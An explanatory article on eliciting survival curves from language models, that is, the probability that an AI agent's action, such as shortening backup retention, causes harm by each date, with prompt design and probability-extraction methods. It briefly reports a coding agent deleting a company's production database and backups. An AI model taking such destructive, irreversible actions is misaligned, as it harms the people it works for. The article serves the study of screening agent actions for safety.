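# Asking language models for survival curves: how likely an action is to have caused harm by each date

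## What a survival curve for an action is

A survival curve for an action gives the probability, at each date after the action, that a particular harm has not yet happened. Suppose an AI agent that manages a company's servers proposes to save storage by deleting backups after 7 days instead of 90. The harm is the permanent loss of data that the company needs. Before the agent goes ahead, someone can describe the change to a language model and ask for the probability of that loss within a day, within 30 days and within a year. Subtracting each probability from one gives three points on the curve.

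The danger of the change depends on how long data loss can go unnoticed. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter in the company's book on keeping large services running, notes that people will probably notice quickly if a whole database empties, while a gradual loss may take days to reach the right person's attention. A study of 19 data recovery efforts at Google found that the hardest ones involved slow corruption or deletion, discovered weeks to months after the faulty software went live. Backups going back 90 days have a good chance of including a copy from before the fault, but if they go back only 7 days, every copy may already be damaged by the time anyone looks.

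### Why a single answer is too little

The simplest thing to ask the language model is "is this harmful?" A yes or no loses the size of the risk: a reviewer who reads "yes" cannot tell 2% from 60%. A single probability fixes that but still leaves out the timing. "6%" on its own has no definite meaning, because the chance of a loss by tomorrow and the chance of a loss by next year are different quantities. Even "6% within a year" fits very different situations. Here are invented figures for two companies at which the same change carries the same one-year risk:

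| Probability of permanent loss | Within 1 day | Within 30 days | Within 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old-copy company: some needed files may exist only in the old backups | 5% | 5.5% | 6% |
| Slow-fault company: the live database is complete, but a slow fault may damage it later | 0.02% | 0.5% | 6% |

At the old-copy company, nearly all the risk comes from the first night's clean-up, which deletes every copy older than a week. Someone should look through those copies first or move them to cheap storage. Going back to 90 days of backups a month later would avoid at most half a point of the 6-percentage-point risk, because most of the harm would already have happened. At the slow-fault company, inspecting the old copies first would achieve almost nothing, but going back to 90 days after a month would avoid up to 5.5 points. Detecting faults faster would also help. Google says Gmail's developers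 run checks that catch data-damaging bugs within 24 hours, and with detection that fast, a week of backups may well be enough.

AI agents have already caused harm at the fast end of this range. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the founder of PocketOS, a small software company, said that a coding agent deleted the company's production database and its backups on April 24, 2026, with a single call to its cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss among the results. Asking only about the first day would have covered almost all of the risk from an action like that one, but almost none of the risk at the slow-fault company.

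Engineers make a similar distinction for products. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency NIST, compares quality (the share of units that meet the specification when new) to a snapshot and reliability to a motion picture.

### Definitions

Time zero is the moment from which the clock runs, normally the moment at which the agent carries out the action. A horizon is a length of time after that, such as 30 days. The cumulative harm probability, F(t), is the probability that the specified harm has occurred by time t, and the survival curve is

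S(t) = 1 − F(t),

the probability that it has not. A loss within 30 days is also a loss within a year, so F(t) can never fall as the horizon lengthens and S(t) can never rise. This requirement is called monotonicity.

The notation comes from the study of things that wear out. NIST treats F(t) as a curve that climbs to 1, because every fuel pump eventually fails. But most actions never cause the harm in question, so S(t) for an action may level off at, say, 0.94. The NIST handbook also describes F(t) as both the probability that a randomly chosen unit fails by time t and the proportion of the population that fails by then. These are interchangeable for pumps, but a particular company shortens its retention period only once, and there is no obvious population of such events to count. F(30 days) is then a judgment about a single case. Frequencies become relevant only when someone collects many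 such judgments and compares them with what happened.

The interval hazard is the probability that the harm occurs in an interval, given that it had not occurred before the interval began. Suresh, Severn and Ghosh (2022), in *Survival prediction models*, show how to build the curve from these hazards. If h₁, h₂ and so on up to hₖ are the hazards of successive intervals, and the k-th interval ends at time t, then

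S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₖ).

Suppose the hazard is 1% for the first day, 2% for the rest of the first month and 5% for the rest of the year. Then S(1 day) is 0.99, S(30 days) is 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.970, and S(1 year) is 0.970 × 0.95 = 0.922, so the one-year probability of harm is about 7.8%. We multiply because the company gets through the year unharmed only if it gets through the first day, then the rest of the month, then the remaining eleven months. Adding the three hazards would give 8%, which is slightly too high, because the final 5% applies only to the 97% of cases still unharmed after a month. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) applies the same reasoning to cancer patients, whose chance of going 45 days without a relapse is the chance of getting through the first 36 days times the chance of then getting from day 36 to day 45.

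An interval's hazard can also be calculated from S, as the drop in S over the interval divided by S at its start. For the last eleven months of the year, the hazard is about 0.5% at the old-copy company and 5.5% at the slow-fault company, a tenfold difference even though their one-year figures are identical. Hazards over intervals of unequal length are easy to misread. At the slow-fault company the risk per day is constant, but the hazard rises from 0.5% in the first 30 days to 5.5% in the following 335 because the second interval is longer.

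How the hazard changes over time is often the most useful thing to know about a risk. In Clark and colleagues' medical examples, the hazard falls for patients recovering from surgery, rises for leukaemia patients, and rises and then falls for tuberculosis patients. With the backups, the hazard falls steeply if the danger comes from what the first clean-up deletes, and stays flat if slow faults turn up at a steady rate. It could rise if staff forget about the change and keep assuming they can recover files from two months ago.

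Right-censoring happens when follow-up ends before anyone sees the event, so we know only that it had not happened by then. If the company closes on day 90 with its data intact, we know that it went 90 days without a loss, but not whether it would have lost data later.

Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about one in twenty actions given a 5% chance of causing harm within 30 days should have caused it by then. Discrimination is the ability to rank cases by risk, which researchers often measure with the concordance index, or c-index. Coherence means that the stated probabilities follow the rules of probability, whether or not they are accurate. A model can have some of these properties without the others. One that gives every action the same 3% chance of harm at every horizon is perfectly coherent and may be well calibrated at one horizon,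 but it doesn't help anyone decide which action to stop.

### A zero-shot judge and a fitted survival model

A zero-shot judge is a language model that makes a judgment from a prompt alone, without training or worked examples for that task. For the backups, the prompt would describe the company, the change and the harm, and the model would reply with probabilities. The model can still draw on its general training text, which may well include many accounts of companies that lost data and engineers' advice on how long to keep backups. But nobody has adjusted the model to a record of what happened after changes of this kind.

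A fitted survival model starts from such a record. Suresh and colleagues describe a version in which the analyst divides the follow-up time into intervals and makes a table with one row for each interval that a subject entered unharmed. Each row is marked 1 if the event happened in that interval and 0 if it did not. With months as intervals, a company that lost data in the third month after the change contributes the rows 0, 0, 1. A company whose records stop in the fourth month, with no loss so far, contributes four zeros. Any method that predicts yes-or-no outcomes, such as logistic regression, can then estimate the hazard for each month from these rows and any other data in the table about the companies. Multiplying the (1 − hazard) terms gives a curve for a new company. This curve cannot rise, because no term exceeds 1, but the curve from a zero-shot judge that answers separately about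 each horizon can.

In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on cancer patients. They tested the zero-shot judge by turning each patient's record into a short written case description and asking the model for 21 survival probabilities, one for every half-year from 0 to 10 years. Their fitted models were random survival forests, which average many decision trees built to handle censored data. They fitted a separate forest for each type of cancer in each of two datasets. The forest for breast cancer in the larger dataset was trained on about 37,000 patients, while the language model was given only the description of the patient it was assessing.

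That gap in data is the main argument for fitted models, and Zambrano Chaves and colleagues conclude that they still dominate wherever there is enough data to train them. The argument for the zero-shot judge is that it can be used on a wider range of questions. A forest trained on breast cancer patients is of no use for a question about backups. A language model will answer that question too, though its readiness to answer is no evidence that the answer is good. The same researchers see zero-shot models as most useful where a specialised model is unavailable or impractical to build. Actions by AI agents look like such a case, because they are varied, many are new, and a company that has shortened its retention period once has at most one row of data about doing so.

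A language model can also be a fitted survival model. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis*, trained one on pairs of patients with recorded outcomes to pick the patient who would have the event first. They score a new patient by comparing that patient with a fixed set of earlier ones and counting how often the model ranks the new patient as riskier. The result is a risk score based on follow-up data, not a survival curve, because it doesn't give a probability for any date. A language model is a zero-shot judge only if it hasn't been trained on outcomes for the task.

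### Where the idea comes from

NIST traces the methods and vocabulary of reliability to nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers, who needed to set profitable rates. Engineers call the mathematics reliability analysis, and medical researchers use the same mathematics under the name survival analysis. Researchers have only recently begun asking language models for the numbers, and some of the early work, such as *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, concerns patients. *Multimodal Survival Analysis with Locally Deployable Large Language Models* (2026) asked a model for survival probabilities at 1, 3 and 5 years based on a pathology report, then fitted a simple curve through the answers.

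In a separate line of work, language models have become very good at forecasting world events. In a summer 2026 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion on another set of questions, though its human forecasts date from 2024.

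It is less clear how much of this skill carries over to actions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that the top systems are usually specialised, with forecasting software built around the language model, so they differ from a model given only a prompt. He also lists conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens, among the remaining challenges. The question about the backups calls for a conditional forecast because it asks what follows if the agent makes the change.

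The third source is a set of proposals to screen an AI's actions by their predicted probability of harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes one such proposal. This use is the closest to the backup example and the least tested. Most tests so far concern patients and world events, not the actions of AI agents. One likely reason is that hospitals record when patients die and forecasting platforms record how their questions turn out, but most companies probably don't track what a changed setting led to a year later.

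## Writing the question and choosing the form of the answer

People who ask a language model how likely the backup change is to cause data loss may mean different things. They may mean losses that occur within a year or losses that someone discovers within a year, and some may assume that staff will restore the old setting as soon as a problem appears. Each reading has its own survival curve, so if the question doesn't specify the reading, nobody can check the model's number later.

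For the backups, a prompt that settles most of this could read:

> At 02:00 on 1 March, an AI agent will shorten the company's backup retention from 90 days to 7. A "loss" occurs when a staff member asks for a file or database record that nobody deleted on purpose, and the support team confirms in writing that no copy survives. The date of the loss is the date of that confirmation. Assume that staff keep checking the backups monthly, as they do now, and restore the 90-day setting if a check gives them reason to. No loss can occur after the company closes. Give the probability of at least one loss within 1, 7, 30, 90 and 365 days of the change.

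### The event and its date

A stranger must be able to check from records whether the event happened, so "serious data loss" is too vague. Researchers who test language models on world events write similar questions. The template in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) gives the condition that must be met, the deadline, today's date and the number of days between the two dates. The number of days is redundant, but including it removes a calculation that the model could get wrong.

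The date of a loss depends on which event the question counts. Suppose a faulty program overwrites a table on day 20, the clean-up deletes the last good copy on day 27, and an accountant looks for the table on day 75. Dating the loss from the deletion of the last good copy puts it in F(30), while dating it from the discovery keeps it out until F(90). The earlier date is closer to what the company cares about, but there may be no record of it. The discovery date is easy to verify, but using it moves every loss later, so a low F(30) no longer means that little went wrong in the first month.

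A question with a deadline can also resolve "yes" long before that date, but it can't resolve "no" until the deadline. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a question from December 12, 2023, on whether SpaceX would launch a spacecraft and return it from orbit by June 2024. It resolved "yes" on March 14, 2024.

### Time zero and the horizons

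The same paper separates the question date, which is the cutoff for information the model may use, from the date when the outcome is determined. A question about an action needs a third date, time zero, because the agent may make the change days after the model answers.

Published prompts sometimes leave the starting point unclear. Survprompt, the system that Zambrano Chaves and colleagues built for their cancer study, prompts the model for survival at times "in years from now". In one of their two datasets, survival is measured from when a laboratory sequences the patient's tumour, and in the other from the first systemic treatment, such as chemotherapy. The sample prompt doesn't define "now". A difference of a few weeks probably matters little over ten years, but it could matter a great deal with the backups, because the first night's clean-up may carry most of the risk.

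The most useful horizons are dates when something changes. Day 1 comes just after the first clean-up. By day 90, every copy the first clean-up deleted would have expired under the old setting too, so any later loss has to come from the shorter window itself.

A question needs clearly defined answers as well as a clear start and horizon. A prompt in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) gives the model a cancer patient's notes at hospital discharge and asks it to classify the "90 day survival outlook" as POSITIVE or NEGATIVE. The prompt sets no probability cut-off, so a patient with a 30% chance of dying could get either label.

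### Later monitoring, reversal and competing events

Medical statisticians encountered the problem of reversal with patients who start a treatment after a doctor has estimated their risk. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four quantities that are all called risk. In the backup example, restoring the 90-day setting corresponds to starting the treatment. Let T be the time of the loss and V the time the setting is restored.

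In an invented example, a thousand companies shorten their retention, and 100 of them lose data in the first 90 days. On day 90, half of the other 900 restore the old setting. During the rest of the year, 45 of the 450 companies that kept the short setting lose data (10%), as do 9 of the 450 that restored the old one (2%). If nobody had restored the old setting, 10% of all 900 would have lost data.

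| Question about the first year | Name in medicine | Formula | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, whether or not staff restore the old setting | Ignore treatment | P(T ≤ 1 year) | 15.4% |
| Loss or restoration, whichever comes first | Composite | P(min(T, V) ≤ 1 year) | 59.5% |
| Loss before any restoration | While untreated | P(T ≤ 1 year and T < V) | 14.5% |
| Loss in a world where nobody ever restores the old setting | Hypothetical | P(T ≤ 1 year), with V set to infinity | 19.0% |

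The first row is normally the right one for deciding whether to approve the change, since it describes the risk the company will actually face. But only the hypothetical risk can guide a decision about whether to intervene later, including a decision about the restoration itself. Van Geloven and colleagues give the medical example of QRISK3, a tool that estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. Its developers used people who were not taking statins at the start and ignored whether they began later. A doctor who reads the result as the risk without statins will underestimate that risk and may fail to prescribe them. In the same way, a manager who sees 15.4% and cancels the monthly check as unnecessary may end up with a risk of 19%.

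A fitted model's predictions reflect how the patients in its data were usually treated. Because a zero-shot judge is not fitted to such data, the prompt has to specify what treatment to assume.

A competing event makes the harm impossible or ends exposure to it. If the company closes in June, it can't lose data in September. Competing events can reverse a comparison. In *Considering Questions Before Methods in Dementia Research With Competing Events*, Rojas-Saunero, Young and colleagues (2023) used records of Dutch smokers to estimate that quitting raised the 20-year risk of dementia by 2.1 percentage points (the "total effect"). They also estimated that if nobody had died during the 20 years, quitting would have lowered the risk by 2.7 points (the "controlled direct effect"). Both estimates are uncertain enough to be compatible with no effect, but their signs differ because smokers who die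 early don't live to develop dementia.

A similar problem arises if an agent proposes to shut down a customer database. The shutdown lowers the probability that the database later leaks because the database no longer exists, so a judge that reports only this probability makes the shutdown look like a safety measure. Rojas-Saunero and colleagues suggest reporting the effect on deaths next to the effect on dementia. The equivalent here is to ask for the probability of the competing event as well. *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models*, a comment on the analysis of clinical trials, likewise says analysts should state which of these effects they want to estimate.

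### The comparison with not acting

Companies with 90 days of backups lose data too. To find out how much risk the change adds, one has to ask for a second curve, for the same company over the same horizons but without the change, and take

F(t | act) − F(t | abstain).

If the one-year probability of a loss is 14.2% with the change and 5% without it, the change adds 9.2 percentage points.

The two prompts should differ only in the action. If the first one mentions that the agent has decided to save storage, the model may infer that the company is short of money and careless about its systems. Any such problems would exist whether or not the change goes ahead, so either both prompts should mention the decision to save storage or neither should.

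Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, make the comparison in log-odds. They propose a guardrail around an AI system that only makes predictions. Before releasing a prediction, the guardrail compares the probability of a harmful event H if the prediction goes out with the probability if the system abstains. The log-odds of a probability p are

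logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

and the guardrail withholds the prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by a threshold α or more. The system's designers choose H, a yes-or-no event whose definition includes no horizon. One can put the horizon into the event, for instance "a loss within 30 days", and then compute for each t

logit F(t | act) − logit F(t | abstain).

For 14.2% against 5%, this is −1.80 − (−2.94), or about 1.15, which means that the change roughly triples the odds of a loss.

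The plain difference and the log-odds can rank actions in opposite orders. Going from 40% to 50% adds 10 percentage points but only 0.41 in log-odds, while going from 0.001% to 0.01% adds only 0.009 points but 2.30 in log-odds. A guardrail on the log-odds with α = 1 would let the first action through and stop the second, even though the first causes 10,000 extra harms per 100,000 cases and the second only nine. For an ordinary harm like data loss, the plain difference is the better guide because it measures the extra losses. The log-odds make more sense for a catastrophe, where a tenfold rise in a tiny probability deserves attention.

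They also require the model to estimate tiny probabilities accurately. Bengio and colleagues keep every probability between ε and 1 − ε, for a small fixed ε, so that the log-odds stay finite. If ε is 0.01%, the rise from 0.001% to 0.01% disappears. Recording both curves is safest, since anyone can then calculate either measure.

The prompt should also define "abstain". The guardrail's logic depends on abstaining being the cautious option, and Bengio and colleagues note that cases where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis. For example, if the company's disks will be full by Friday, leaving the backups alone may bring the database down, so the prompt should specify whether abstaining means buying more storage or doing nothing. Bengio and colleagues also point out that many releases, each acceptable by itself, could add up to a large effect, so they set a separate limit for the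 system's whole period of use.

Comparing the two curves by their hazards in each interval can mislead, because a hazard covers only the cases that are still unharmed, and the action can change which cases those are. Suppose a few companies depend on files that exist only in old backups, and the action destroys those files on the first night. The companies still unharmed on day 2 are the less vulnerable ones, so the hazard from then on may be lower with the action than without it, even though the action has protected nobody. For this reason, Rojas-Saunero and colleagues prefer differences in cumulative risk, which compare the same individuals under both courses of action.

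### Four forms of answer

**Cumulative probabilities on a grid.** The main Survprompt prompt takes this form, with survival probabilities in place of harm probabilities. It asks for an explanation followed by the 21 half-yearly probabilities, each paired with its date. The template gives the first pair as (0.0, 1.0) and has the word "estimate" in the other twenty. The prompt also states that accuracy is the only important factor and that the patient may live for more or less than ten years. It doesn't state that the curve must not rise, but one sentence would be enough to add this.

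A grid needs no conversion, and one can compare each number directly with what happened by that date. For rare harms, it is better to ask for F than for S, because 0.02% and 0.5% are easier to tell apart than 0.9998 and 0.995.

**Interval hazards** are answers to conditional questions, such as how likely a loss is by day 30 if none has occurred by day 7. For example, a model might give hazards of 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6% for five intervals that end on days 1, 7, 30, 90 and 365.

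| Interval | Hazard | Probability that the loss falls in this interval | F at the end of the interval | Hazard per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 to 1 | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1% |
| Day 1 to 7 | 2% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Day 7 to 30 | 2% | 1.9% | 4.9% | 0.09% |
| Day 30 to 90 | 4% | 3.8% | 8.7% | 0.07% |
| Day 90 to 365 | 6% | 5.5% | 14.2% | 0.02% |

The last value of F comes from 1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.94). Adding the hazards would give 15%. The two forms contain the same information, since the hazards can also be calculated from the curve, but only hazards guarantee a survival curve that never rises. *From Detection To Anticipation* (2026) forecasts when a speaker will stutter, using 15 hazards at intervals of a tenth of a second to keep its curve from rising.

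The intervals are again of unequal length, so the last column shows the trend. The danger is fading, although the final interval has the highest hazard.

Even the fading has two possible explanations. The company may become safer with time. Or the model's curve may reflect uncertainty about whether the company is fragile or sturdy. Each day without a loss is then evidence that it is sturdy, so the hazard falls even though neither kind of company becomes safer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) raises the same issue about AI agents, whose failure rate seems to decline during long tasks. A mixture of tasks with different constant hazards would also produce that pattern.

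Conditional questions are easy to misread. The 6% in the last row is the probability of a loss by day 365 given no loss by day 90. The unconditional probability of a loss by day 365 is 14.2%, and the probability that the loss falls between days 90 and 365 is 5.5%. Some forecasting tests, such as *SocietyBench* (2026), include questions of this last kind, on whether an event will occur within a certain window. A window probability equals F at the end of the window minus F at its start. In the backup example it is close to the hazard, but if half of the companies had already lost data by day 90, a hazard of 6% would mean a window probability of only 3%.

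Splitting the period into intervals has not noticeably improved forecasts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on 100 yes-or-no questions with four models from 2024. One prompt told the models to estimate a probability for each interval before the target date and then combine them. It produced slightly smaller errors than a plain prompt, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The questions all came due within a few weeks, which left little time to divide up, so this is weak evidence about horizons of a year. The only two prompts that made a clear difference in the main analysis made forecasts worse.

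For agents that work in steps, the risk of harm *at* step h is different from the risk of harm *by* step h. Suppose an agent does something harmful at steps 2 and 5 of a six-step task. The step-by-step record is no, yes, no, no, yes, no, and the cumulative record is no, yes, yes, yes, yes, yes. Only the cumulative record can give a survival curve. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) use step-by-step labels in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* and say explicitly that they are not cumulative. The risk at each step can rise and fall without any incoherence, so one minus that risk is not S, which can never increase.

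The question can also fix the probabilities and ask for the dates at which F reaches them, which gives points on the same curve. *LEAP* (2026), a forecasting method for language models, takes the same approach to quantities such as closing prices, using values at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. In the backup example, if the hazard is constant within each interval, F reaches 1% on day 1, 5% on about day 31 and 10% on about day 153.

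A harm that will probably never happen has no median date, unlike a closing price, which always has a median. The question therefore has to use low probability levels, and the prompt has to allow "never" as an answer. Far-off dates also distort the mean. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, a 2025 survey, members of the public guessed which year the public would name in a forecast about AI. Their median guess was 2050 and their mean guess was 2118.

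The second Survprompt prompt asks for the median survival time as a single whole number of days. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues call this number the expected survival, which normally means the average. The median and the average can differ greatly. With a constant hazard, for example, a median of two years corresponds to an average of 2.9 years.

Most actions have neither a median nor a finite average time to harm. If fewer than half of such changes ever lead to a loss, there is no median, and if some never do, the average is infinite. The usual substitute is the restricted mean, the area under S up to a fixed date. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues calculate it from their grid over ten years. For the backups it comes to about 328 loss-free days out of 365. But one can't recover the curve from the restricted mean. A change with a 10% chance of a loss on the first day and no risk afterwards would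 score about 329, though it calls for quite different precautions.

People's answers depend on the form of the question, even though the grid, the hazards and a full set of dates can all describe the same curve. The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked AI researchers when machines would be able to outperform human workers at every task. The 50% point was 34 years away when respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and 17 years away when they gave years for fixed probabilities. Earlier surveys found a gap in the same direction, and nobody knows which form is more accurate. If language models' answers also depend on the form, two curves, such as those for acting and abstaining, are comparable only when both come from the same form of question.

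## Getting the probability: stated numbers, token probabilities and repeated sampling

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software picks one. Someone who wants to know the risk of data loss within 30 days can read the number the model writes, look up the probabilities it calculated for the next token, or ask the same question many times and count the answers.

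### The stated number

A verbalized probability is a probability that the model writes in its answer. The prompt asks for a percentage, the model writes "1%", and a program extracts the number. Survprompt, the cancer system described earlier, works this way. The method works with any model that produces text, lets the model reason before it answers, and can cover every horizon on the grid in one answer.

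The drawback is that a single number doesn't show how much probability the model gave to other answers. If the software always picks the most likely token, it outputs "1%" whether the model gave that answer nearly all of the probability or only slightly more than "2%".

### Token probabilities

The simplest way to use token probabilities is to ask a yes-or-no question. The prompt describes the change to the backups, asks whether a loss will occur within 30 days, and tells the model to answer in one word. A program then looks up the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and divides the first by their sum. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.03 and "No" has 0.90, the result is 0.03 / 0.93, or 3.2%.

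The remaining 0.07 in this example belongs to other openings, such as "It" or "Based". *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) calls this the unexpressed mass. It is worth recording because a ratio calculated from 93% of the probability is more trustworthy than one calculated from 5%. Variants such as "yes" and "YES" should count towards the answer they express.

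The other version asks for a percentage and averages over all the numbers the model might write. Suppose it gives weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 to the answers 1, 2, 5 and 10%. The average is

0.50 × 1% + 0.30 × 2% + 0.15 × 5% + 0.05 × 10% = 2.35%,

while the most likely written answer is 1%. More than half of the 2.35% comes from the two highest answers, which have only a fifth of the weight between them. The average is therefore sensitive to whether those unlikely answers make sense.

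Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, built a forecasting system around this average. Models usually report the logarithm of each token's probability, so if wᵢ is the log-probability of the candidate number Pᵢ, the formula is

P̂ = Σ exp(wᵢ) Pᵢ / Σ exp(wᵢ).

Dividing by the sum of the weights matters when the program sees only the few most likely tokens, whose weights don't add up to 1. The system also reports the weighted standard deviation of the candidates, 2.2 percentage points in the example, as a measure of uncertainty. It describes how much the model's possible answers differ, and the true risk could still lie far outside that range.

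Small probabilities are harder to read from token weights because a number like 0.5 may take up several tokens. Its weight is then the product of the weights of "0", of "." after "0", and of "5" after "0.". A program that reads only the first token may confuse 1%, 1.5% and 10%, because all three can begin with the token "1".

### The share of "yes" among repeated answers

The third method asks the model the yes-or-no question many times, with some randomness in token choice, and takes the share of "yes" answers as the probability. One "yes" in 30 runs gives 3.3%. The method works without access to token probabilities, and the model can reason from scratch in each run.

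A model can reach opposite conclusions when asked the same question more than once. In *TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models predict deaths in intensive care, one model assessed the same patient ten times. One answer listed only signs of deterioration and predicted death, while another listed only signs of stabilisation and predicted survival. Counting how many answers predicted each outcome shows that the case was uncertain, which neither of these answers showed on its own.

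### Confidence in an answer is not the frequency of an event

The weight on "Yes" and the share of "yes" answers can both be far from the event's probability, because a model may give the more likely answer every time. Consider the question "Will this fair die show a six?" The best one-word answer is "No", and a good model would give it in every run, with nearly all of the weight. Both methods would then put the probability of a six near zero, when it is 17%. Similarly, an event with a 60% chance could get a "yes" in every run. For the backups, a model could consistently put the chance of a loss within 30 days at, say, 2% and never answer "yes".

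Training on outcomes makes it more reasonable to treat the token weight as the probability of the event. Jang and colleagues explain that such training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. This penalty is lowest on average when the weight on "Yes" matches how often the event happens in similar cases. A zero-shot judge has had no such training for the task, so there is no reason to expect its weight on "Yes" to match that frequency. Asking the judge for a percentage at least requests the probability of the event directly.

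### Comparisons on factual questions

Most early comparisons concern a model's confidence in its own answers. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) compared three estimates of the chance that each of GPT-3's solutions to arithmetic problems was right. The first was a number the model stated, after being trained to do so on about 10,000 addition, subtraction and similar problems. The second was the probability of the solution's own tokens. The third was the probability the model gave to "True" after being trained to judge its solutions as true or false.

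On problems with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the stated number had the smallest mean squared error, at 0.220, compared with 0.374 for the probability of the solution's tokens and 0.337 for the probability of "True". On multiplication and division, the stated number had the largest error, at 0.155, compared with 0.104 for the solution's tokens and 0.117 for "True", and a constant guess would have done about as well (0.153). The solution's tokens probably did badly on the first set because a model that can name many primes splits the probability among them, so each one gets a low probability. A yes-or-no question about a loss doesn't have this problem, because it has only one right answer.

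Later work also conflicts. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, note that Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated in 2023, while a 2024 comparison found token probabilities better for less common questions. Their experiment suggests one reason for the disagreement. In 20 settings (five open models, each tested on four sets of questions), they kept each model's answer and stated confidence fixed and changed only the text that came before the answer when they read its token probability. That text was either the question alone or the full prompt that had produced the answer.

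The average token score rose from 0.149 to 0.732. The chance that a right answer had a higher token score than a wrong one also rose, from 57% to 76%, while the same measure for stated confidence stayed at 70%. Which of the two methods was better calibrated changed in 8 of the 20 settings. Most of the difference came from the wording of the instruction, and moving the word "Answer:" had little effect.

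These were free-text answers. The effect was smaller when the models picked a letter from a list, which is closer to choosing between "Yes" and "No". In that format, which method ranked better never changed, though one of the five models still showed large shifts in calibration. Kim and Kang did not test closed models or let models reason before answering. Still, the result is another reason to make the prompts for acting and abstaining differ only in the action.

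### Comparisons on future events

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compared stated numbers with repeated answers on 100 real events from prediction markets. The researchers asked each of five models for a probability, and separately asked it for a yes or no ten times. In a third version, the model also gave its confidence in each yes or no, and the researchers weighted the answers by that confidence. The table gives Brier scores, the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

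| Model | Stated probability | Share of "yes" in 10 runs | Share weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.165 | 0.239 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.166 | 0.231 | 0.201 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.173 | 0.241 | 0.189 |
| Grok 4 | 0.186 | 0.238 | 0.205 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.196 | 0.267 | 0.214 |

The unweighted share was hardly better than answering 50% every time, and for one model it was worse. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the coarse steps, since ten runs can only give 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. But rounding to the nearest tenth adds less than 0.001 to a Brier score on average, so the steps alone can't explain a gap of 0.04 or more. Random variation between runs accounts for some of it. The rest probably comes from the problem with the die, which is that a yes or no doesn't record how likely the event seemed. The improvement from adding confidences fits that explanation.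 The comparison may also favor the stated numbers, because models in this benchmark are given current market prices, which are much easier to reuse in a percentage than in a yes or no.

The results for calibration were more mixed. The calibration error, which is the average gap between the probabilities and the observed frequencies, was 0.020 for GPT-5's stated numbers and 0.071 for its share of "yes". For Llama 4 Scout, the stated numbers had the larger error (0.153, compared with 0.129). The researchers also asked for the probability of "no" as well as "yes" and averaged the two implied probabilities of "yes", which improved calibration for four of the five models. For the backups, that would mean asking for the probability of a loss and the probability of no loss.

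Jang and colleagues used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to predict deaths from the records of intensive-care patients. They compared the risk stated in a single response with the share of repeated responses that predicted death. It took around 30 responses for the share to rank patients better than the stated risk. About 13% of the patients died, and a harm with a probability of 1 or 2% would probably need many more responses.

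The evidence for averaging over candidate numbers is more indirect. On 72 test events, Soru and Marshall's system had a Brier score of 0.186, against 0.236 for GPT-4o alone. But the system also searched for news and trends, and its designers fitted a correction to the outcomes of other events. They did not test the averaging separately, so its contribution is unclear.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, ran a cleaner test on a different task. They had language models judge which of two texts people would prefer, mostly by giving scores from 1 to 9. In 92 of 120 cases, averaging the possible judgments, weighted by token probability, picked the right text more often than using the most likely judgment, partly because the most likely scores often tied. With GPT-4o, they tied in 17% of pairs on one benchmark, and the averages pointed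 to the right text in 72% of those pairs. Two actions that both get a stated risk of "1%" could likewise have different averages, although nobody seems to have tested this for harm probabilities.

### Reasoning can settle the answer too early

Letting a model reason before it answers can ruin its token probabilities by pushing them all close to 0% or 100%. When gpt-oss-120b answered directly, its confidence in the more likely outcome ranged from 50% to 100% across 3,228 patients. When it reasoned first, its confidence was at least 99.98% for every patient.

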